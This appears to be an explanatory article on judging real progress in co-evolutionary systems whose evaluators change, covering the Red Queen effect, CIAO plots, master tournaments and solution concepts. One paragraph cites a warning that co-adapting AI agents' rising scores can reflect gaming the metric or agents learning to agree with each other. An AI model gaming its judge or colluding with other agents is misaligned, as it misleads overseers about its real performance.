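# Measuring Real Progress When the Scoring Function Keeps Changing

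## Why can a score change without the system getting better or worse?

People usually judge a learning system's progress by a number that should go up, such as games won, tests passed or marks from a judge. The number is easy to interpret while the games, tests and judges stay the same, but they often change. A chess program that trains by playing its own latest version meets a new opponent after every update, and the developers of a language model may retrain the judge that marks its answers halfway through training. The score then depends on both the system and what it is measured against, and a change in either can raise or lower it. Biologists met this problem in the 1970s, when they asked why species that keep adapting do not become any safer from extinction. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs by variation and selection, met it in the 1990s. It has come back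 with language models that train alongside their evaluators.

In a simple case, a population of simulated robots called pursuers tries to catch a population called evaders. In each generation, the computer runs a set of chases and counts the catches. The pursuers with the most catches and the evaders with the most escapes leave offspring, which are copies with small random changes. If the goal is better pursuers, the pursuers are the *solver*, the system we want to improve, and the evaders are the *evaluator*, which determines the solver's score. The roles are swapped if the goal is better evaders. An evaluator can also be a set of tests, a judge or a learned reward. In *co-evolution*, the solver and evaluator both change in response to each other.

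If the evaders had stayed fixed, a rising catch rate would have meant better pursuers, apart from some luck. When the evaders evolve too, it means only that these pursuers did better against these evaders than their parents did against theirs. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call a graph of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" because it compares individuals by a measure that itself varies unpredictably. That is slightly too strong. The graph can't show whether the pursuers have improved, but a catch rate stuck at 0 or 1 does show that one side has outstripped the other so completely that selection can no longer favor good pursuers over bad ones. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement.

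### The Red Queen effect

Suppose the pursuers catch half of the evaders in generation 1 and half in generation 200. The two populations may not have changed in any way that mattered. They may both have become much faster, or both slower, or they may have cycled through tricks and counter-tricks and ended up where they began. The catch rate is 0.5 in both generations in every case. The *Red Queen effect* occurs when a solver changes but its scores don't show it because its evaluator has changed too.

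The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a given group of organisms, a species' chance of dying out in the next million years did not depend on how long it had already existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). A starting set of N0 species then shrinks as N(t) = N0·e^(−δt), with a constant extinction rate δ, and loses half its members every (ln 2)/δ million years. This is odd if adaptations accumulate, because an older species has had longer to adapt and should be less likely to die out. Van Valen's explanation was that other species make up a large part of any species' environment, and they adapt too,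 which soon erodes any advantage it gains.

Palaeontologists dispute the law of constant extinction, as Solé and *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) both acknowledge. The measurement problem arises whenever the evaluator changes, whether or not the law holds. Van Valen's hypothesis also allows for species to improve over time while the forces acting on them change, as *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post explaining his hard-to-find 1973 paper, notes.

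Dawkins and Krebs drew out the consequence for measurement a few years later in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on prey, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and the exchange can escalate. In a passage that Cartlidge and Bullock quote, Dawkins and Krebs see no general reason to expect animals to have more success against their *contemporary* enemies or prey as evolution goes on. The restriction to contemporaries matters because a modern predator might still outclass the prey of a million years ago.

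The catch rate can also change while both sides improve. Dawkins and Krebs observed that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. If evaders that get caught leave no offspring, while pursuers that miss a catch only go hungry, the evaders may improve faster and the catch rate will fall for a while. The decline reflects the difference in pace between the two sides, so the pursuers may still be faster than any before them.

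Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of trees competing for sunlight. Each tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, but the neighbours grow taller too, so the average tree gets the same sunlight as before and needs more resources to grow its trunk. A forester who recorded only the light per tree would see no change even if the forest had doubled in height.

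Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied the Red Queen effect by co-evolving simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by small neural networks, in a series of papers from 1994 to 1996 that Cartlidge and Bullock review. Scores against current opponents could not show whether either side had made progress, so in 1995 they proposed plotting how current individuals perform against ancestral opponents.

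When a system plays a symmetric game against an exact copy of itself, and a draw counts as half a win, its expected score is 0.5 whether it plays like a beginner or a world champion.

### Splitting a change in score

Solver x gets a score s(x, e) from evaluator e. In the pursuit game, this score is the fraction of chases that end in a catch. If the pursuers in successive generations are x1, x2 and so on, and the evaders are e1, e2 and so on, then the recorded scores are s(x1, e1), s(x2, e2), s(x3, e3) and so on. Both the pursuer and the evader change from one score to the next.

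The change from one generation to the next splits into a part due to the solver and a part due to the evaluator. One way to split it holds the old evaluator fixed while the solver changes, and then lets the evaluator change:

s(x2, e2) − s(x1, e1) = [s(x2, e1) − s(x1, e1)] + [s(x2, e2) − s(x2, e1)]

The first bracket is the solver's part: new pursuers against old pursuers, both chasing the old evaders. The second is the evaluator's part, with the new pursuers chasing first the old evaders and then the new ones. It is just as legitimate to compare the pursuers on the new evaders instead:

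s(x2, e2) − s(x1, e1) = [s(x2, e2) − s(x1, e2)] + [s(x1, e2) − s(x1, e1)]

Both equations are always true because the middle term cancels in each. Evaluating them requires two numbers that the run never recorded, s(x2, e1) and s(x1, e2). Getting those numbers requires keeping the old pursuers and evaders and playing the missing chases.

In a hypothetical run, pursuers and evaders have both simply become faster, and the recorded score is 0.5 in both generations. The new pursuers catch 0.7 of the old evaders, while the old pursuers catch only 0.3 of the new ones. The pursuers have therefore gained 0.2 against the old evaders (0.7 − 0.5) and 0.2 against the new ones (0.5 − 0.3). The change in the evaluator, here the evaders, contributes −0.2 in either case and cancels the gain. Here it makes sense to say that the pursuers are 0.2 better, even though the recorded score doesn't show it.

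In a variant of this example, the recorded score is still 0.5 both times and the new pursuers still catch 0.7 of the old evaders, but the old pursuers catch 0.6 of the new evaders. This could happen if the old evaders nearly always dodged left and the new pursuers lean left in advance, which works very well against them. Selection then favours evaders that dodge right, even though these happen to be slower runners. The old pursuers lean neither way and catch 0.6 of the new evaders because they are slower, while the new pursuers lean the wrong way and catch 0.5. The new pursuers are therefore 0.2 better than the old pursuers against the old evaders, and 0.1 worse against the new evaders.

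By the same arithmetic, a score can rise while the solver gets worse. If pursuers and evaders both slow down, but the evaders slow down more, the pursuers' score can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the new pursuers do worse than the old ones against either set of evaders.

| What happened | s(x1, e1) | s(x2, e2) | s(x2, e1) | s(x1, e2) | Solver's part, old evaders | Solver's part, new evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
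| Both sides got faster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Pursuers learned to lean left, evaders to dodge right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Both sides got slower, evaders more so | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The left-leaning pursuers' changes of +0.2 against the old evaders and −0.1 against the new ones average to a gain of 0.05. That is the gain they would show against a crowd split evenly between old and new evaders, but there is no particular reason to assume that mix. If a share p of the crowd are old evaders, the gain is 0.2p − 0.1(1 − p), or 0.3p − 0.1, which is positive when more than a third of them are old and negative when fewer are. Whether the pursuers improved therefore depends on which evaders one expects them to chase, and measuring the scores more precisely would not change that.

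Brockhurst and colleagues' classification of biological contests helps show when the two routes should agree. In some contests, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits, such as the length of a weevil's snout and the thickness of the camellia fruit wall it must bore through. In the notation above, s(x, e) = f(a(x) − b(e)), where a and b are the two traits and f is an increasing function. A longer snout helps against every wall, so the solver's part has the same sign whichever evaluator is held fixed, though its size may differ. In other contests, the outcome depends on how well two traits match, as when a parasite matches its host's genotype, and a change that improves the fit to one opponent can worsen the fit to another. The left-leaning pursuers are in this group, as is rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one rival and loses to the other. Brockhurst and colleagues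 conclude that escalation and matching often operate at the same time in nature, so an observer cannot safely assume that a contest depends only on a difference between traits.

The recorded scores do not show which case one is in. A record of 0.5 followed by 0.5 is compatible with any values for the two missing scores. More scores are missing as the run goes on, because T generations give only T recorded scores out of T² possible pairings of solver and evaluator. Cartlidge and Bullock ran their own populations for 256 generations, which gives 256 recorded pairings out of 65,536. They remark that testing the other pairings in nature would require cloning or time travel, but in a simulation it requires disk space to save past generations and some computing time to run the pairings.

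### Where solver and evaluator change together

Self-play in games is the most familiar setting. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses language models to write warriors, small programs that fight inside a shared computer memory in the game Core War. Each new warrior faces the champions of all previous rounds, so the opponents used for scoring change from round to round. When several agents learn at once, a score can overstate or understate how good their strategies are. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose test games include predators chasing prey, reports agents that earned the expected average reward while their play was far from equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change), and stronger opponents could have exploited them. It also reports agents whose strategies were already close to optimal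 although their rewards had not fully settled.

Training against a discriminator has the same structure, though it isn't a game in the ordinary sense. A generator produces imitations, a discriminator learns to tell them from the real thing, and the discriminator's output is the generator's reward. *Braxlines* (2021) describes a toolkit for shaping the behaviour of simulated agents that includes methods of this kind. The paper reports that the reward is useless for judging final performance because it can change arbitrarily from one training iteration to the next, so the toolkit provides separate measures that are defined the same way throughout learning.

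Learned judges are the newest example of a changing scoring function. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators co-evolve with the agents they score, partly because tasks such as writing papers and proofs have no fixed benchmark that could score the output directly. The search is divided into epochs, and the evaluator can change only between them. A difference between two scores from the same epoch therefore reflects only the solver, while a difference across epochs mixes changes in the solver with changes in the evaluator.

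Scores can drift upwards when a judge evaluates the solver, because a judge, unlike an evader, gains nothing from the solver's failure. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) warns that rising fitness among agents that adapt to one another can reflect gaming of the metric, a loss of diversity, or agents that have learned to agree with each other. The paper bases this warning on earlier literature, not its own experiments, where the extra agent roles had little effect and produced no inflated score.

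## What counts as real progress when there is no fixed measure?

Anyone who claims that the pursuers of generation 200 are better than those of generation 1 has to specify which evaders they are better against and how the separate results are combined into an overall judgment. In *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, Miconi (2007) attributes much of the confusion about progress in co-evolution to researchers not stating these choices. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* also treats judging progress as a distinct problem in this field, because the algorithms have no explicit measure to judge it by.

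The winner of a direct contest between two players is not always the better player. Miconi imagines a player A that beats every opponent except one, called Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z beats A, but few people would prefer a training run that ended with Z to one that ended with A. A better comparison tests A and Z against the same set of other opponents, so the choice of that set is part of what "better" means.

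### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi defines three kinds of progress, which differ only in the set of opponents. *Local progress* means that new solvers do better than their ancestors against the current opponents. *Historical progress* means that they do better against all the opponents the run has produced so far. *Global progress* means that they do better against all possible opponents, including those no run has produced.

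Suppose past evaders dodged left and current evaders dodge right. A third kind of evader, which doubles back, is possible but has never appeared. Two pursuers could succeed the original pursuer. One leans right in advance, and the other is a charger that is faster but can't turn around.

| Pursuer | Catches of evaders that dodge left (past) | Catches of evaders that dodge right (current) | Catches of evaders that double back (never met) |
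|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Right-leaner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Charger | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The right-leaner makes local progress because it catches 0.5 of the current evaders, compared with the original's 0.3. If past and current evaders count equally, it makes no historical progress, because its average over the two is 0.40 and the original's is 0.45. The charger makes both local and historical progress, averaging 0.65 over the evaders met so far. But it makes no global progress if all three kinds of evader count equally, because its average is then 0.47, compared with the original's 0.50.

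Natural selection acts only on success against current opponents, so it directly produces only local progress. Experimenters can also select for historical progress by keeping past opponents in an archive and using them for selection, but no similar method exists for global progress. According to Miconi, early work on co-evolution often assumed that local progress would add up to historical progress, and historical progress to global progress. The right-leaner is a counterexample to the first assumption, and the charger is a counterexample to the second.

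### Why nobody can observe global progress directly

One obstacle is that there can be too many possible opponents to test them all. *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, by Pagie and Mitchell, uses a task where the solver is a rule that updates a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The rule sets each cell's next value using only its current value and those of its three neighbours on each side. The row should end up all 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and all 0s otherwise. The evaluator is a set of starting rows. A single answer can be checked by counting, but there are 2^149 possible starting rows (about 7 × 10^44), so researchers can only test a sample.

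The distribution a sample is drawn from decides how much each opponent counts. Giving equal weight to every starting row and giving equal weight to every proportion of 1s both sound neutral, but the first makes a harder test. About 95% of its rows have between 42% and 58% 1s, and near-ties are the hardest to classify, while the second produces many easy rows. Pagie and Mitchell found that one family of rules, which looks for a long block of identical cells and spreads it, can score fairly well when every proportion has equal weight and much worse when every row does. How good these rules are "in general" has no definite meaning until someone picks the weights.

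As with the left-leaning pursuers, whether the charger is better than the original depends on the mix of evaders. If the other two kinds are equally common, the charger is better when fewer than 2/7 of evaders (about 29%) double back. But the run has never produced an evader that doubles back, so its records contain no evidence about that share. Later tests can measure how solvers do against opponents from outside their own run, but only against a sample of those opponents.

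Miconi argues that a global scale of quality exists but is hidden, and he contrasts this view with that of more pessimistic writers, who deny that such a scale exists. He is right once the weights and the rule for combining results are fixed. But two researchers who fix them differently will have two different hidden scales, and a solver can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Better in what sense?

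Even with an agreed set of opponents, there are several ways to judge a solver by its results. Sevan Ficici, whose work Miconi draws on, calls a rule for doing this a *solution concept*. Before the search begins, it divides all possible solvers into those that count as solutions and those that don't.

The most common concept is the highest average result, also called maximum expected utility. *Pareto dominance* avoids averaging. One solver dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and the solutions are the solvers that nothing dominates. The third concept is *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The three concepts can disagree even in a small game, such as this one between four pursuers and three evaders, where the evaders gain whatever the pursuers lose:

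| Pursuer | Evader runs straight | Evader zigzags | Evader hides | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Tracker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Plodder | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Ambusher | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The sprinter has the highest average, but the equilibrium pairs the tracker with the evader that hides, because no other pursuer catches more hiders and no other evader does better against the tracker. The sprinter can't be part of an equilibrium here, because evaders facing it would all hide, and the tracker is better at catching hiders. Pareto dominance rules out only the plodder, which the tracker matches or beats in every column. The ambusher has a lower average than the plodder but isn't ruled out, because no other pursuer catches every evader that runs straight.

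Each concept has a drawback. The average depends on how the evaders are weighted. In this table, the tracker's average passes the sprinter's once more than about 54% of evaders hide, with the rest split evenly. Pareto dominance often rules out too few solvers. Miconi reports experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which over 75% of the explored solvers were non-dominated, and he expects the problem to be worst in rich games, where a simple opponent can often exploit some weakness in an otherwise strong player. An equilibrium may require a *mixed strategy*, which picks among several fixed strategies at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Computing such an equilibrium and scoring players against it is a separate problem.

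Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, use average performance as their measure for predator and prey robots, partly because an equilibrium solution need not perform well against opponents in general. The tracker, for example, has a guaranteed catch rate of 0.5, but its average catch rate is 0.13 lower as a result. That tradeoff is good if the evaders will study the pursuer and adapt, but poor if they come from a fixed group that mostly runs straight or zigzags.

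### Can a rejected solution come back?

Ficici asked whether an algorithm that periodically reported the best solution found so far would report better and better solutions as the list of known opponents grew during a run. That depends on the solution concept. If it is *monotonic*, a solution that another has replaced as the best never becomes the best again, however many opponents the algorithm finds later.

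The highest average is not monotonic. In the table above, the sprinter leads the tracker by 0.67 to 0.53. If the search finds two more evaders that hide, with the same results as the first, the tracker leads by 0.52 to 0.48. If it next finds two more that run straight, the sprinter leads again, by 0.60 to 0.51. The pursuers haven't changed and the algorithm has kept every result, so the leader changed twice only because of the order in which the search found the evaders.

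Miconi reports that Ficici proved the Nash equilibrium is monotonic. An equilibrium stops being one only when somebody finds a better reply for one of the sides. That reply stays on the list of known strategies, so the same set of strategies can't become an equilibrium again, although the sprinter could still return as part of an equilibrium with a new evader. Pareto dominance is monotonic only under certain conditions. Some condition is necessary if the solution is a single pursuer, because a new evader that only the plodder could catch would put the plodder back among the non-dominated pursuers.

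Miconi describes a monotonic concept as one under which historical progress implies global progress. The concept itself defines what counts as "better", so this progress doesn't guarantee a higher average score against unseen opponents. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to keep every opponent it has ever met and test candidates against all of them, which soon takes too much computation. Miconi therefore expects many researchers to stay with the average, which is simpler and closer to what people usually mean by "better". An algorithm that uses the average will identify the best solver once it has seen enough opponents, which may be most of the search space.

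### Games in which the true quality is known

In most applications, nobody can compare a player's score against opponents with its true quality, because the true quality is unknown. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, avoided this problem with three "number games", whose strategies are simple enough for an external metric to measure directly. They could then compare a player's perceived performance, which depends on its opponents, with its performance on the external metric.

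Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, restate two of the games for players that are pairs of numbers, x and y. In the sum game, the player with the larger x + y wins. In the intransitive game, the players compare only whichever number differs less between them, and the player with the larger value wins. Raising both x and y is still a sure way to improve, so x + y can serve as an external measure of quality in both games.

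In the sum game, a newcomer that beats the current player always has a higher measure, x + y, but in the intransitive game it can have a lower one. The player (2, 1) loses to (−1, 2), because they are closer on y and 2 is more than 1. The player (−1, 2) loses to (0, 0), because they are closer on x, and (0, 0) loses to (2, 1), because they are closer on y. A run could go around this loop forever, with each newcomer beating the player it replaced while x + y went from 3 to 1 to 0 and back to 3.

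Watson and Pollack concluded that this kind of intransitivity produces oscillation. They also found that a run can oscillate and fail without it, either because strategies have several dimensions or because perceived performance differs from external performance.

Intransitivity doesn't always stop progress. Funes and Pujals studied about the simplest co-evolutionary algorithm possible, which randomly changes the current player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. Suppose each change moves the player to a random point within distance 1. In the intransitive game, exactly half of the winning steps then make the player worse, lowering x + y by 0.35 on average, but the other half raise it by 0.85 on average, so the player gains about 0.25 per winning step.

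Funes and Pujals proved a more general result for games in which winning depends only on the difference between the two players. The algorithm moves at a steady average speed in the direction of the average winning step. If the winning steps balance exactly, that average is zero and the player wanders at random, even though each version beats the one before. If the average step points into a region where the player loses to its ancestors, later versions lose to early ones with a probability that approaches 1. For games with three winning and losing sectors, they found that neither holding a tournament among several new versions nor accepting only versions that beat the last N generations stops the random wandering in the balanced case. But exact balance is rare, so they expect the algorithm to make progress in most games.

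### How co-evolution fails

The loop from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) to (0, 0) and back is an example of *cycling*, in which a population returns to strategies it had abandoned, even though each change was an improvement against its opponents at the time. Simione and Nolfi describe how this can happen with two populations. For example, predators might use strategy A, which works against prey strategy B. The prey switch to C, which works against A, and the predators respond with D. If B works against D, the prey go back to B and the predators to A.

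Pagie and Mitchell describe a case from earlier experiments on the 149-cell task. The starting rows swung back and forth between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, while the rules swung between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Each time the rules switched, they did better on the current rows. But on random rows, either answer is right about half the time, so the rules had not improved.

*Over-specialisation* occurs when a population gets better at beating its current opponents and neglects everything else. In the intransitive game, suppose a player starts at (0, 0) and adds 1 to x and subtracts 5 from y at every step. Any two players on this path are closer on x than on y, so each new player, having the higher x, beats all of its ancestors. After ten steps the player is at (10, −50) and x + y has fallen from 0 to −40. A newcomer at (−5, −49) beats it because the two are closer on y, but the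 newcomer would lose to (0, 0) and to each of the nine players in between. Beating every ancestor therefore didn't show that the player had improved on the external measure, or that it could beat a weak opponent of a different kind.

In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon distinguish over-specialisation from *opportunism*, in which a trivial strategy displaces a sophisticated one by exploiting a single weakness. Exploiting weaknesses can also help the solver. When Pagie and Mitchell let the starting rows evolve on a grid next to the rules, the rows acquired misleading blocks, such as a run of 1s in a row of mostly 0s. These blocks defeated rules that simply spread long blocks, and 86 of 100 runs found a better class of rule, compared with 2 of 100 when the rows were random. The rows then evolved patterns that targeted particular weaknesses of the better rules, and Pagie and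 Mitchell present evidence that this can make the rules less general.

*Loss of contact* is what Cartlidge and Bullock called disengagement, in which one side wins every contest. In the sum game, it would happen if one population had sums between 90 and 100 and the other had sums between 8 and 12. A 12 would then score no better than an 8, and both populations would drift at random. Miconi and Channon had this problem with an algorithm that matches simulated creatures at random and removes any creature that has lost N times. With two populations, one would find a moderately good method and soon beat every member of the other. Miconi and Channon solved the problem by having two members of the same population face the same opponent in turn and comparing how well each did. This works only if contests yield a graded score that distinguishes a narrow defeat from a heavy one.

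Two populations can also settle into a small range of strategies and keep adapting to each other there, with no clear winner, no cycle, and no general improvement. Miconi lists "mediocre stable states" and "collusion" among researchers' names for this.

Simione and Nolfi quote Dawkins and Krebs, who list four possible long-run outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach a definable optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a mutual local optimum, where no small change helps either of them. Or the race may cycle forever. Miconi and Channon see loss of contact as the counterpart of extinction in a simulation, where a beaten population carries on because the program keeps replacing its members. A mutual local optimum resembles a mediocre stable state. In the recorded scores, it may look the same as one side reaching its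 optimum, since the scores can level off in both cases.

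## What do tests against earlier generations show?

Playing the contests that the run skipped can often show whether flat scores hide progress. Cliff and Miller's plot of "current individual versus ancestral opponents" (CIAO) became a standard way to present the results. Most of the methods in this section extend or shorten it.

### Building the table

During the run, the program saves the best-scoring pursuer and the best-scoring evader of every generation, called the *elites*. After the run, each elite pursuer chases the elite evaders of its own generation and all earlier ones. For example, the elite pursuer of generation 5 chases the elite evaders of generations 0 through 5. Each result fills one cell of a grid, with a row for each generation of pursuers and a column for each generation of evaders. According to Cartlidge and Bullock, Cliff and Miller used darker cells for bigger pursuer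 victories, so that hundreds of generations fit into one picture.

This fills only half of the grid, because no pursuer has met an evader from a later generation. Nolfi and Floreano filled in the other half in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. In their *master tournament*, the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation. This gives a complete *generation table*, which holds the scores of each generation's solvers against each generation's evaluators. Miconi and Channon describe this table in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* as two CIAO triangles, one for each population, joined along the diagonal.

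The second triangle is needed for the other way of splitting a change in score, because it contains the contests between old pursuers and new evaders. A CIAO plot for the left-leaning pursuers would have shown their gain against the old evaders but left out the contest needed to see their loss against the new ones.

Only cells in the same row or the same column are comparable. Bader-Natal and Pollack say in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that either the candidate or the test has to stay constant. Moving down a column changes the pursuers and keeps the evaders fixed, while moving along a row does the reverse. The scores recorded in training lie on the diagonal, where each step changes both.

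How well the diagonal matches the recorded score depends on how a run picks its training opponents. Nolfi and Floreano scored each robot against the best opponents of the ten previous generations, so the training scores correspond to a strip of cells beside the diagonal. The strip has the same defect as the diagonal, because the ten opponents change from one generation to the next.

### Reading four patterns

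In the hypothetical tables below, each cell gives the share of chases that end in a catch. If both sides improve steadily, the table looks like this:

| Pursuers of generation | Evaders 1 | Evaders 2 | Evaders 3 | Evaders 4 | Evaders 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
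| 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The catch rate rises down every column, so later pursuers are better against every generation of evaders. It falls along every row, so later evaders are harder for every generation of pursuers to catch. The diagonal stays at 0.5. If neither side had changed, every cell would be 0.5. If both had got worse at the same pace, the trends down the columns and along the rows would be reversed.

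Cycling needs at least two tactics on each side. Suppose that pursuers either chase or wait, and evaders either hide or run. Chasing works against hiding, running works against chasing, waiting works against running, and hiding works against waiting. In each generation, the side that has just done badly switches tactics:

| Pursuers of generation | Evaders 1 (hide) | Evaders 2 (run) | Evaders 3 (run) | Evaders 4 (hide) | Evaders 5 (hide) | Evaders 6 (run) |
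|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chase) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (chase) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 (wait) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 (wait) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 (chase) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 (chase) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Rows 5 and 6 repeat rows 1 and 2, so the pursuers have completed a cycle. Pursuers always catch 0.8 of the evaders from one generation earlier, 0.2 from three generations earlier and 0.8 from five generations earlier. The cells for each of these gaps form a line parallel to the diagonal, so in a longer run a regular cycle appears as dark and light diagonal bands, as Cliff and Miller predicted.

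In the next table, the pursuers forget something. The evaders of generations 1 and 2 hide, and later evaders run. From generation 3 on, the pursuers get better at running evaders down but no longer search for hidden ones:

| Pursuers of generation | Evaders 1 (hide) | Evaders 2 (hide) | Evaders 3 (run) | Evaders 4 (run) | Evaders 5 (run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
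| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The diagonal is the same as in the table of steady progress, but in the first two columns the catch rate drops at generation 3 and doesn't recover. Forgetting can be the first half of a cycle, because evaders that went back to hiding would now do well. This table ends too early to show whether they will.

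Loss of contact leaves a block of identical cells. Here, the evaders of generation 3 have found a hiding place that no pursuer can get into:

| Pursuers of generation | Evaders 1 | Evaders 2 | Evaders 3 | Evaders 4 | Evaders 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

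The block of zeros does not distinguish one pursuer from another, but the first two columns do. They show that the pursuers improved up to generation 3 and had got worse by generation 5, once selection had no differences in score to act on. The recorded scores would show only that the catch rate had fallen to zero.

### Pursuit and evasion in practice

Cliff and Miller's simulated pursuers and evaders evolved both their eyes and their control networks. Pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front, and evaders with eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. Cliff and Miller judged both the pursuers and the evaders to be good, but also "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". Nolfi and Floreano quote this and take it to mean that neither side became steadily more general. They add that it is unclear from the published data whether the runs fell into cycles.

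Nolfi and Floreano used simulations of the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. The predator had a camera, while the prey had twice the top speed but only short-range sensors, with gaps at the rear left and rear right. A chase ended when the predator touched the prey or after 50 seconds. Two populations of 100 robots evolved for 100 generations, and Nolfi and Floreano repeated the experiment ten times. In the master tournament, each pairing met only once, from a random starting orientation, so the result of one pairing is weak evidence unless it fits a pattern across many.

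If progress had been steady, the predators would have won nearly every contest in the half of the square where they came from later generations than the prey, and the prey would have won nearly every contest in the other half. In the best of the ten runs, Nolfi and Floreano found no significant difference between the halves. The scores in that run rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. Scores averaged over all ten runs did not rise. Floreano and Mattiussi, in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, report a similar result for physical robots, which made some progress in the first 20 generations and then levelled off or declined.

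Nolfi and Floreano then watched the robots to find out why. The predators switched between chasing and waiting, and the prey switched between staying still by a wall and moving fast. These strategies beat one another in a circle, as in the cycling table above. In the best run, the prey started moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predators started waiting in generation 10, stopped 28 generations later, and returned to it in generation 57.

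The prey usually switched first. Nolfi and Floreano suspected that it did so because its poor sensors left it little room to refine either tactic. When they gave the prey a wide-angle camera, the average scores of both populations rose over the generations. The same master tournament showed progress once the robots could make it, so the flat curves of the first experiment were not a fault of the test.

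### Tartan patterns

Published tables rarely look like the ideal ones. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots of this kind in the literature. Eight showed progress and four were nearly uniform. The other ten were patchworks of irregular lines and rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call "tartan". None had regular diagonal bands.

The rectangles are periods in which neither side changes much. Suppose two populations evolve to play rock-paper-scissors, and the best players in both start choosing rock in generation 50. Population A switches to paper in generation 55, and population B switches to scissors in generation 60. Every contest between A's best players from generations 50 to 54 and B's from generations 50 to 59 is a tie, so these contests form a rectangle of 5 by 10 generations in a single shade.

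Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with three versions of rock-paper-scissors:

- In the simplest version, each player had three numbers for its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors, so a mutation usually changed its play only a little. The populations went through a full cycle in about 45 generations. The plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after some blurring and edge detection.
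- In the second version, each player was a small machine whose next move depended on its opponent's last one. Most mutations changed its play a lot or not at all. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot was tartan.
- The third version used the same machines but gave every player an equal chance of offspring, whatever its score. The populations drifted at random, and the plot was again tartan.

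A tartan plot can therefore result from irregular cycling or from no adaptation at all. Cartlidge and Bullock told the second and third versions apart by looking at the players' moves. In the second, whenever population B's best player mostly played rock, population A's soon mostly played paper. In the third, where the populations drifted randomly, one population's moves did not help predict the other's. They compared one representative run of each version and did not measure how different the two tartan plots were. This is enough to show that the pattern is ambiguous, but not how often people would misread it.

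Cartlidge and Bullock expect cycles to be irregular as a rule. A cycle is regular only if each side always takes about the same time to find its next counter-move, and random mutation seldom works so evenly. In the second version, population A took 14 generations, from 23 to 37, to find the answer to paper. Loss of contact makes the timing more irregular, because a side that loses every contest drifts until it happens to find something that works. Cartlidge and Bullock did get clear bands from a simulation of three bacterial strains that displace one another in a circle. All three strains were always present somewhere on the simulated surface, so none had to be rediscovered.

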